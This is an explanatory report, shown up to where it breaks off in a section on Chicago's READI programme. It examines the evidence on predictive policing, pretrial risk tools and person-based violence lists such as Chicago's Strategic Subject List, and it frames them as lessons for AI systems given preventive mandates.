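# Lessons from predictive policing for AI systems tasked with preventing harms in advance

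## What are predictive policing and pretrial risk tools?

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where police patrol and whom they watch. Courts use pretrial risk tools to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. American police departments and courts have used such tools for more than a decade, and many British police forces make forecasts too.

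Both kinds of tool operate under a preventive mandate, which is the authority to watch people or places, predict harm and act before it happens. AI systems are starting to receive similar mandates. Some sift camera footage for the state, and others scan chatbot conversations for signs of planned violence. These uses are too new to have much of a track record, so the obvious place to look for evidence is police forecasting, which has been through years of daily use, field trials and court cases. The comparison is limited because most of the older tools are simple models that use a few columns of police or court records to forecast fairly ordinary events, such as burglaries and missed hearings, whereas an AI system might read everything a person writes and might have to look for a harm that has never happened before.

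### Four steps

A preventive mandate has four steps: collecting data, scoring, deciding and intervening. In burglary forecasting, the police department collects reports of past burglaries, and a program uses them to give each block a risk score. A commander decides which blocks are risky enough to need attention that night, and patrol cars park there.

*Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments by Walter Perry and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes much the same process as a cycle of data collection, analysis, police operations and criminal response. Criminal response means what offenders do after the police act. They may stop, move or carry on, and the result shows up in the next round of data.

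RAND's cycle includes the decision in police operations rather than giving it a separate step. The decision deserves its own step because different people are often responsible for the score and the decision. Thurston County, in Washington State, tells the public that its pretrial tool "does not make decisions" and that judicial officers do, after considering the law, the evidence and both lawyers' requests. How much the score influences those officers is a separate, empirical question.

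Intervention also deserves more attention than it usually gets. RAND called it a myth that accurate predictions automatically bring large reductions in crime. Its guide sorted interventions into generic ones (more officers in the risky area), crime-specific ones, and problem-specific ones that address whatever makes a location dangerous. RAND hypothesized that the more complicated responses would cost more and work better.

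### Three kinds of tool

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. It can work because crime clusters. According to RAND, offenders tend to repeat the kinds of crime that have succeeded for them, close to the same place and time. In Philadelphia, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and a colleague found that for two weeks after a shooting, another one within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected. Ratcliffe described the finding in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of the proceedings of a 2024 workshop.

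The best-known commercial product, PredPol, adapted its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks, because one burglary similarly raises the risk of another nearby. The same group may come back, or the place may have a weakness that others can exploit. A typical system of this kind uses the types, times and locations of reported crimes to produce a map with high-risk boxes about 500 feet across. Officers then patrol the boxes or leave a marked car there. Other designs use more inputs. One patrol-management system took account of the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Risk terrain modelling maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a location where nobody has yet reported a crime.

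These tools don't cover every kind of crime. RAND judged that the theory behind predictive policing fits robbery, burglary and theft between strangers best, and relationship violence and vice less well. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at the same National Academies workshop, knew of no examples of predictive policing aimed at fraud or other white-collar crime.

Person-based prediction uses a score or list to identify who is likely to commit or suffer violence. In the conventional version, someone adds up a person's known risk factors; the newer version feeds the same factors into a statistical model that returns a percentage. Typically, the score or place on the list is based on a person's police record, and officers then visit with a warning, an offer of help, or both. Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave residents a number from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of being a "party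 to violence", according to a review of the field by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. That term covered both shooters and victims, so the same number could be a reason to protect someone or to watch them, with no indication of which.

A pretrial risk tool is a score of how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. A prominent example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Nine facts from administrative records go in, among them the person's age at arrest and whether the current offence is violent; separate scores for a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest come out; and a judge releases the person, attaches conditions or orders detention. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and researchers then validated it on another 500,000 from a different mix of places, according to Advancing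 Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). Some tools take in far more. The one in Washington, D.C., has 43 factors, including drug test results and social circumstances, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* notes. (The organisation promotes pretrial assessment, which is worth remembering when its summaries are favourable.)

RAND's definition of predictive policing was wider than this and included software that helps detectives match suspects to past crimes. The New York police have such a tool, Patternizr, which links related burglaries and robberies across precincts. They use it to investigate crimes rather than to act before a harm occurs.

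### How to count a tool's errors

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people for their risk of committing a violent offence in the coming year, and a year later we know who did. The figures are invented, and real data are seldom this complete because they usually cover only arrests or reports.

| Predicted risk | People | Event occurred | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
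| 4% | 750 | 30 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The base rate is the share of a population in which the predicted event occurs. In the table it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent.

Before anyone can act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system or its users act. Put it at 15 percent. The police now flag everybody in the top two rows, 250 people, of whom 70 go on to offend. The common error measures all follow from that:

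- Sensitivity is the share of real future events that the system flags: 70 out of 100, or 70 percent. The miss rate is the remainder, 30 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with no future event whom the system flags anyway: 180 out of 900, or 20 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the event does occur: 70 out of 250, or 28 percent.

The false positive rate is easily confused with precision, the share of flags that are correct. In this example the false positive rate is 20 percent, but 72 percent of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate is measured against all 900 harmless people, while precision is measured against only the 250 people the police flagged. A fifth of the 900 is 180 people, so wrong flags outnumber the 70 correct ones. If the tool's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its flags will be wrong when the event is rarer.

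If the threshold rises to 30 percent, the police flag only the top row. Precision rises to 40 percent and the false positive rate drops to just under 7 percent, but sensitivity falls to 40 percent, so the system misses 60 of the 100 future offenders. The model is the same at both thresholds, and the choice between them depends on which mistake someone considers worse. Setting the threshold is therefore part of the deciding step, even when a software vendor does it in advance.

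A tool is calibrated if 20 percent of the people it gives a 20 percent risk have the predicted event, and likewise for every other score. The tool in the table is perfectly calibrated: 30 of the 150 people in the 20 percent row offend, as do 40 of the 100 in the 40 percent row and 30 of the 750 in the 4 percent row. Yet most of its flags are false at either threshold. A tool that gave all 1,000 people a score of 10 percent would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. The same arithmetic applies to place-based prediction, with squares on a map instead of people.

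### From crime maps to risk lists and back

Police predicted crime long before they had software. A sergeant would send extra officers to streets that seemed prone to crime. Ratcliffe thinks the newer tools should be judged against this older method, because it was also biased and was even harder to inspect: "The comparison point is not no policing." In the mid-1990s a federally backed programme began teaching crime analysts to use mapping software, and computer maps of "hot spots", the small areas where crime concentrates, became standard.

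Police began moving from mapping past crime to forecasting it at the end of the 2000s. RAND credits the idea to William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, who by 2008 was speaking publicly about using analytics to anticipate gang violence. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held two symposiums on predictive policing in 2009 and 2010 and funded seven agencies to develop predictive models. PredPol grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010.

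Publicity greatly overstated what the technology could do. An IBM advertisement showed an officer reaching a convenience store just before the robber did. News reports suggested that PredPol could literally foresee crimes, citing the arrest of two suspects in a parking garage as proof. RAND pointed out that the software had sent officers to that area because thieves had recently been breaking into cars there.

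Police began compiling lists of people at about the same time. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began flagging residents, some of them minors, as likely future offenders in 2011, and Chicago launched its Strategic Subject List in 2012. Los Angeles ran a person-focused programme called LASER. More courts adopted pretrial tools over the same decade. In 2017, 14 states enacted laws on pretrial assessment or passed bills directing the development of a local tool.

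Several of the best-known police programmes closed in 2019 and 2020. Field trials of place-based tools had by then produced modest results at best. Los Angeles shut down LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime. Chicago retired its list in 2019 after the city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poorly trained staff and weak controls on access. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Pasco County ended its programme only when it settled a civil-rights suit in 2024.

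### Use in 2026

Courts still use pretrial tools. In a 2019 survey, nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one, and in January 2026 Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, described them as widespread in US courts. Missoula, a small city in Montana, completed 1,185 PSAs in 2025, according to quarterly figures in the Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Missoula* (2026).

Police use is much harder to count, partly because the term "predictive policing" has become unpopular. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many early programmes had ended or changed their design, but that predictive analytics are now commonly part of everyday police systems. SoundThinking, for example, absorbed the clients of Geolitica (formerly PredPol), and its *Predictive Policing Alternatives* presents its ResourceRouter software as a way to avoid the biases of predictive policing. According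 to the same page, ResourceRouter analyses crime and other data to identify high-risk areas for each shift. That is place-based prediction by any ordinary definition, and the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, lists the product under predictive policing in its entry *Worcester Police Department*. SoundThinking (2025) reported that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024.

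In its *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked US agencies whether they did predictive policing, which it defined as "using computer models to predict where crime will occur". A department that scored only people could therefore truthfully answer no. In Britain, Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces used predictive systems, and Amnesty International gives the number as at least 33 forces. Amnesty campaigns against the practice, so it may define the category broadly.

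Police are adopting newer AI mostly for tasks other than prediction. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments using it to search and sort body-camera footage, surveillance video, jail calls, social media records and case files. Some departments also have software that drafts officers' reports from body-camera recordings. Individual officers use publicly available AI tools as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Most of this belongs to the collecting step, but crime data is drawn from police reports, so a mistake in an AI-drafted report could affect a later prediction.

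At a roundtable that the National Policing Institute (2026) convened in April, 83 percent of the agencies present had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and 44 percent had provided no AI-specific training. Agencies that attend such an event are probably more interested in AI than most, so the 83 percent figure likely overstates adoption nationwide. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who spoke at the National Academies workshop, expects forecasting to merge with newer AI and become one of many functions in the software that departments already use.

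## Does predicting where crime will happen reduce it?

Supporters of place-based prediction make three claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it proved another. The first is that the forecast is accurate, meaning that more crime happens in the areas it flags than in areas picked at random. The second is that it beats an ordinary map of past crime, which a department can make with a spreadsheet. The third, which matters most to the public, is that crime falls when police patrol the areas it flags. An accurate forecast can still be no better than a map of past crime. Even one that is better can fail to prevent any crime if officers never reach the flagged areas or do nothing useful there.

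Before-and-after figures from police departments don't settle whether predicting crime reduces it. According to the R Street Institute's *What works in American policing, part 6*, Atlanta's police piloted the PredPol software in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those zones while it rose in the others, and the department then adopted the software citywide. With only two pilot zones, it's hard to separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed there that year.

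### The aftershock model

PredPol's software lays a grid over a city and estimates a crime rate for every square, 150 metres on a side. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the formula:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square at time t. The background rate, μ, is a constant that reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. The sum runs over the square's earlier crimes, and tᵢ is the time of each one. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then decays exponentially at rate ω. Over all future time, the increase adds up to θ, so θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off. If θ is below 1, a run of aftershocks eventually dies out.

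In an invented example, suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or three to four a year. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day, so the effect of a crime halves about every seven days. Burglaries occurred in the square two days ago and ten days ago.

- Background: 0.0100
- Burglary two days ago: 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2) = 0.0164
- Burglary ten days ago: 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.0074
- Total: 0.0338 crimes per day

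The two burglaries have more than tripled the square's rate, but the chance of a crime there during a 12-hour shift is still under 2 percent. A square with a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime would rank higher. The model therefore works much like a map of long-term hot spots, adjusted for recent crimes.

Early each morning, the program estimated μ, θ and ω from the last 365 days of crime reports. It calculated the probability that each crime was an aftershock of an earlier one, used those probabilities to update the three values, and repeated both steps until the values settled. The 20 highest-ranked squares in each police division became the boxes on the officers' map. The formula has no term for patrols, so when officers prevent or discover crimes in a square, the next forecast uses the resulting crime reports without accounting for the officers' presence.

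### Accurate compared with what?

The cleanest way to measure the accuracy of forecasts is to keep them from the police. Mohler and colleagues did this in two divisions of the Kent police in England on 58 days in early 2013. For each 12-hour shift, the program and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes per division, and nobody sent patrols to either set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on 117 days when officers were patrolling the other method's boxes. They also calculated how accurate a simple map of the previous week's crimes would have been.

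Share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes:

| Division | Random boxes | Map of last 7 days | Analyst | Aftershock model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The model was clearly better than chance, and its lead over the analyst was statistically significant in all three places, but at least 90 percent of crime happened outside its boxes. Most boxes also contained no crime. In Southwest, the program drew about 4,680 boxes over the 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, roughly one per hundred boxes.

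The best-known criticism of the software, The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), examined 23,631 forecasts that the company, since renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. The rate in Los Angeles was higher, but each box there covered three types of crime, while each Plainfield forecast named only one. Crime is so rare on a single block during a single shift that any forecast at that scale will usually miss. Judging the software therefore requires knowing how often a plain map would have been right.

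The Plainfield figure also can't show that patrols failed. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) counted only boxes that no officer had visited, because no reported crime after a visit could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the visit had deterred a burglar. Some crimes in the unvisited boxes may also have gone unreported. It looks worse for the programme that officers seldom visited the boxes, since a forecast can't reduce crime if nobody acts on it. Visits were so rare that the journalists first assumed the records were incomplete.

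### The missing rival

In Kent and Los Angeles, the model beat particular analysts who were not hard to beat. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day researching known prolific offenders and where they lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts mostly put boxes near the latest crimes. None of the three analysts in the accuracy tests did measurably better than a seven-day map. Depending on the division, 7 to 20 percent of the boxes that analysts chose were in squares that had no crime during the entire study.

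The model beat the seven-day map as well. Mohler and colleagues did not test a map of the whole past year in these trials, which would have used the same stretch of data as the model. Such a map might have done well, because the model's boxes hardly moved. In Southwest, 97 percent of them were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there thirty days later. The figures for the analyst's boxes were 27 and 3 percent. Much of the model's advantage may have come from using a year of data instead of a week, with the aftershocks adding little.

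Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, did include the long-term map in their comparison. Before running a field experiment in Pittsburgh, they tested ten forecasting methods on three years of the city's past data, predicting homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault a week ahead. Assuming police could cover only 1 percent of the city, the most accurate method was ranking map squares by their average number of crimes over the past 12 months. Three neural networks were almost as accurate, and the basic aftershock model was the least accurate.

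This doesn't settle the question for burglary, because the theory there relies heavily on repeat offences nearby, and because the Pittsburgh team used a somewhat different version of the aftershock model. Mohler and colleagues also cite earlier work on past data in which statistical models beat hot spot maps, including maps of long-term homicide risk. Still, a department may not need a complicated model to find its worst blocks.

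The wider research literature is large but offers little direct evidence on whether prediction reduces crime. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, gathered 161 studies of place-based forecasts that combine several sources of data. All but six tested their forecasts only on past data. Of the 134 that tested a full prediction model in this way, 130 reported favourable results, and the reviewers suspect that researchers whose models failed were less likely to publish. Among the exceptions, one team added hotel reviews to its model and another added street-level and satellite images, but neither got a significant improvement.

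### What happened when officers followed the forecasts

In a trial between November 2011 and January 2013, police in three Los Angeles divisions patrolled the boxes for a total of 510 division-days. Each day the program and an analyst drew separate maps, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, so neither officers nor commanders knew whether the program or the analyst had drawn theirs. Officers were supposed to spend their uncommitted patrol time in the boxes and use their own judgement about what to do there.

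People usually quote a 7.4 percent reduction in burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which Mohler and colleagues calculated from the algorithm days alone. On those days, crime was lower when officers had spent more time in the boxes, by about one crime per 1,000 minutes. Multiplied by the average patrol time, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the estimated 58 if officers had spent no time in the boxes. On analyst days the same relationship was about half as strong and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, rates the programme "Promising" and instead describes the 7.4 percent reduction as the difference between algorithm days and analyst days.

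The random draw decided whose map the officers used, but not how long they stayed in the boxes. On days with more crime, officers have more calls to answer and less free time, so patrol minutes and crime could move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody. The researchers noted that the lengths of stops were consistent with new calls cutting them short. They also didn't test whether the relationship between patrol time and crime differed between algorithm days and analyst days. Going by their published standard errors, the difference could easily be chance.

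The random draw does support a simpler comparison, between total crime on the two sets of days. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day under the algorithm and 8.9 under the analyst. The trial therefore offers little evidence that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's reduces crime. The similar totals don't prove that the algorithm was useless, though, because an effect of the size the researchers estimated would be hard to see in counts this noisy.

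Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

Researchers without a stake in the product they tested have reported less favourable results. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, whose results RAND published in 2014, compared three areas where forecasts guided patrols with three control areas and found no significant effect overall. According to *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, property crime fell by 35 percent for the first four months where the department had assigned staff specifically to the project, but the improvement didn't last. RAND's evaluators thought that organisational problems had kept the police from delivering enough patrols, or that the programme's design was at fault. If they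 were right, the trial is weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts, but it is still relevant to a police chief, who would face the same organisational problems.

### Too few crimes to count

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, took the existence of forecasting software for granted and asked what officers should do with it. They used HunchLab, a program that combined crime history with information such as household income and the locations of schools and bus stops. A random draw split 20 police districts into four groups of five:

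- Officers heard about the day's boxes at roll call.
- A marked car spent the shift patrolling the boxes.
- Officers, often in plain clothes, did the same in an unmarked car.
- The police carried on as usual, without access to the forecasts.

The experiment targeted property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, violent crime for three months the following winter.

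Property crime in and around the boxes was 31 percent lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the plausible range ran from 73 percent less crime to 78 percent more. The roll-call briefings and unmarked cars had no clear effect on property crime. Violent crime was higher in the marked-car and roll-call districts than in the control districts, but those differences weren't significant either.

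The trial had low statistical power, so it was unlikely to detect an effect of realistic size. In the five control districts combined, the areas under study had just 68 property crimes during the summer phase, so a 31 percent reduction amounts to about 21 crimes. The winter phase had only 24 violent crimes. Precise forecasts are generally harder to test because smaller boxes and shorter time windows contain fewer crimes, so it takes a larger or longer trial to show that patrols prevented any.

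The conditions of the experiment were also unfavorable to HunchLab. The software had to select three boxes in every district, even quiet ones, and on about 40 percent of summer shifts there was no property crime anywhere in the control district to predict. It also slightly randomized its selections, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. The control districts had ordinary policing rather than patrols guided by a hot spot map, so even a clear drop in crime would not have shown whether the forecast or just the extra car caused it.

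Ratcliffe and colleagues reported that neither the fall in property crime nor the rise in violent crime in the Philadelphia programme was statistically significant. Later summaries have made these findings sound firmer than they are. CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme "Ineffective", reports both as significant, and the 2024 systematic review also calls the fall in property crime significant.

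### Patrols on foot in Pittsburgh

The most encouraging trial ran in Pittsburgh for a year from November 2017. Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each of the city's six police zones in half. Every week they picked hot spots in both halves but gave the police only those in one half, alternating between the halves each week. The police had 36 hot spots at a time, covering 0.5 percent of the city. Officers visited when they had time, for an average of 35.5 minutes per hot spot per day. Department policy was to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement.

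Over the year, the hot spots that the police knew about had 71 serious violent crimes, 25 percent fewer than the 95 in the hot spots hidden from them. If the patrols had no effect, a gap at least this wide between two such counts would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. The study's regression gives a much smaller margin of error, probably because it pools the hot spots with hundreds of thousands of weekly counts from squares that had almost no crime. The result is promising but less certain than the paper makes it look.

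Foot patrols had a statistically significant effect, but car patrols did not. Officers decided whether to walk or drive, so the difference might partly reflect when and where they chose to walk. The researchers checked whether officers were favouring or avoiding the most violent squares and found no sign of it.

The researchers selected half of the hot spots, the "chronic" ones, with the plain 12-month average. They selected the other half, the "temporary" ones, with a neural network that predicted short-term flare-ups. Of the 24 fewer crimes, 19 were at the chronic hot spots. So most of the benefit in the best field result for predictive policing came from places that could be found without machine learning.

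The neural network is easier to defend for spreading patrols more widely than for its accuracy. A long-term average keeps sending officers to the same few blocks, and people elsewhere who are at nearly as much risk see no benefit. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9 percent of Pittsburgh and the chronic ones less than 2 percent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues were willing to give up some accuracy to spread the patrols more fairly. That trade is reasonable, but PredPol built its name on a different selling point.

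### What the patrols add without a forecast

Research on hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on small high-crime places however they find them, helps explain these results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomized trials, but statistically significant in both cases. Nearby areas also tended to benefit, although critics had long suspected that offenders would just move there.

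In *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime*, Braga and Weisburd (2020) estimate that hot spots policing reduces crime by about 8 percent on average, using the Campbell review's statistical measure. Their estimate is 16 percent with another measure, which they consider better suited to comparing crime counts between places.

Extra police attention in high-crime places therefore seems to reduce crime somewhat, even with an ordinary map. So researchers who compare forecast-guided patrols with business as usual, as in Philadelphia, should expect some benefit even if the forecast adds nothing to what the department already knew. To show that the software itself helps, they would need to compare forecast-guided patrols with equally intensive patrols guided by a good long-term map. The Los Angeles trial came closest to this by comparing the software with an analyst's map, and total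 crime hardly differed.

What officers do when they arrive may matter more than how a department picks the location. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) covers 56 studies of policing aimed at disorder, such as public drinking and vandalism. Community and problem-solving work had the strongest effects, while aggressive order maintenance had no significant effect. The Pittsburgh patrols fit this pattern, since police analysts counted four arrests during more than 24,000 hot spot patrols and the half-hour after each one. Low arrest numbers don't show how residents felt about the patrols, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues say someone should find out before a city expands such a programme.

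Local gains may also be hard to notice across a city. The 24 crimes in Pittsburgh were 1.6 percent of the year's serious violent crime. *More than meets the eye* (2025), a paper in *Crime Science*, states that earlier research had not yet answered whether hot spots policing lowers citywide crime.

Field trials of place-based forecasting from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. At the National Academies workshop in 2024, a speaker was still suggesting randomized trials as a way to validate the models. The Los Angeles and Philadelphia trials tested the Geolitica and HunchLab programs as they were in 2015 or earlier, and the products have since changed. SoundThinking bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed it, and later took over Geolitica's customers.

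## Does predicting who will be violent prevent violence?

Officers can patrol a block that software flags as dangerous, but it's less obvious what they should do about a person who might shoot somebody or become a victim. Some evidence comes from Chicago, where police scored people for their risk of violence from 2012 to 2019, and researchers later ran a randomized trial that offered jobs and therapy to men at high risk.

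### The first list

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the Strategic Subject List from Chicago police data. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which scored people only by the number of their first- and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police arrested Bob with Carl, and somebody later killed Carl, Bob had a first-degree link. If police had also arrested Ann with Bob, Ann had a second-degree link. The formula counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight, and each additional link raised the predicted risk by more than the last. For people with many links, it returned odds of death thousands of times those of the general public. That was probably an artefact of the formula's curve, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

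The score therefore estimated a person's risk of dying by homicide, not of committing one. Police headquarters reviewed the scores, added its own intelligence and chose 426 people, whose names went to district commanders in March 2013.

Headquarters gave commanders little guidance beyond suggesting the department's existing gang programmes. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Most districts told officers to make contact with people on the list, by visiting them or by approaching them when they happened to see them. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people with a representative of a non-profit to warn them that they were in danger. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered to their superiors, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. At some of the others, executives'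 advice included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, even though the formula had selected those people as likely victims.

### Results after a year

The police were unwilling to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues at RAND had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 other people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. Some very close matches existed because district quotas and headquarters' discretion had kept some high scorers off the list. The people on the list still had somewhat higher scores after the weighting, and the researchers adjusted for that difference.

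| Outcome within a year | Likelihood relative to comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

Nothing here suggests that the list protected anyone. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month relative to the long-term trend after the list came out, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers reran the analysis with false start dates in the preceding six months, they found drops at least as large.

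The increase in shooting arrests is harder to interpret. Only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, and the increase was the one significant result among five outcomes. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve crimes, although an arrest doesn't prove that the right person was caught. Headquarters may also have used intelligence to pick people who were already more likely to shoot someone, and weighting can't correct for that because the intelligence isn't in the data.

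The trial run also had little chance of reducing homicide. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so even a perfect response would have prevented just three deaths. Police did little in response to the list. People on it were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a contact with them, but Saunders and colleagues questioned whether this amounted to a prevention strategy. Their study is good evidence that handing out names doesn't reduce violence, but much weaker evidence about whether names combined with a serious programme would.

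The police objected that the evaluation covered an obsolete model. Digital Trends reported that the police were by then using Version 5, which they called "significantly improved". The developers had claimed that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a far better forecast, but it isn't evidence that the police prevented any of the violence.

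### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

Neither the police department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018, the programme had grown to 399,412 people, because the model now scored everyone the police had arrested in a four-year period, whether or not they had any history of violence. An arrest for certain driving offences was enough to get a score. Gunshot victims with no arrest record got no score, because the department had no identification number for them.

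Version 5 used a person's age at their latest arrest, how many times they had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. Younger people scored higher. A successor model, launched in January 2019, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation.

The department used the scores for several purposes that pulled in different directions:

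- They helped select people for "custom notifications", visits meant to connect people at risk with social services.
- District commanders could count them as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders.
- They were part of the department's wider strategy against gangs.
- From 2015, officers wrote them into arrest reports.

Even the visits carried a threat, because under a police order, someone who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if no court had ever convicted them. Arrests also raised a person's score as if they proved an offence, so the extra points remained even after an acquittal.

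The inspector general's office found that the scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. Some records were wrong, such as those showing criminal activity by people who had already died. Every sworn officer could look up a score, and nobody monitored how they used it. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16 percent as confirmed gang members. Senior staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did, and the prosecutor's office and the mayor's office sometimes received scores.

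The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they planned to end the programme. The federal grants, which had totalled $3.8 million, were about to run out, and the department had no plan to continue without them. It ended the programme on November 1, still without a copy of the algorithm. The inspector general published the advisory in January 2020.

### A better forecast

Gun violence may still be predictable even though the Strategic Subject List failed. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records to estimate each person's risk of being shot in the next 18 months. The study focused on victims rather than offenders because the police solve so few shootings. In the early 2010s, fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, so a model trained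 on arrests would mostly predict whom the police catch. Victims are much easier to count, since Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds.

Their model combined many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the ones before it. It used 1,411 facts about each person, including arrests, earlier victimizations and the records of people involved in the same incidents. The researchers trained it on data from earlier years and tested it on 327,181 people with recent police contact, over 18 months starting in April 2018.

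Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) became shooting victims. That was about 106 times the rate for the whole city, which was just under 0.16 percent. A more demanding comparison is with everyone in the test, whose rate was 0.9 percent. The top 500 had 19 times that risk.

Most of the 500 people were not shot, and the group included only 2 percent of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. Widening the group to 4,244 people raised the share of victims it included to 11.5 percent, but the share of its members who were shot fell to 11.5 percent as well. A third of all victims had too little recent police contact to receive a prediction.

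As with crime maps, a simple method did nearly as well as a complicated one. The full model found 486 victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest, and an ordinary linear formula with ten inputs found 419. The extra 67 people matter if someone can help them, but a city without machine-learning expertise could still find about 86% as many victims by using the formula.

These results cannot be compared directly with those of the first Strategic Subject List, which aimed to predict homicides and had a one-year follow-up. They do show that police records can identify a small group in real danger. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the predictions are good enough to help prevent shootings, but prevention also requires an intervention that works.

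### Jobs and therapy

READI Chicago offered men a subsidized job for up to 18 months, at 29.5 hours a week and starting at the minimum wage. On three mornings a week they attended cognitive behavioural therapy, where they learned to notice the quick judgements that can turn an argument into a shooting and practised other responses. Outreach workers helped them with housing, legal trouble and disputes.

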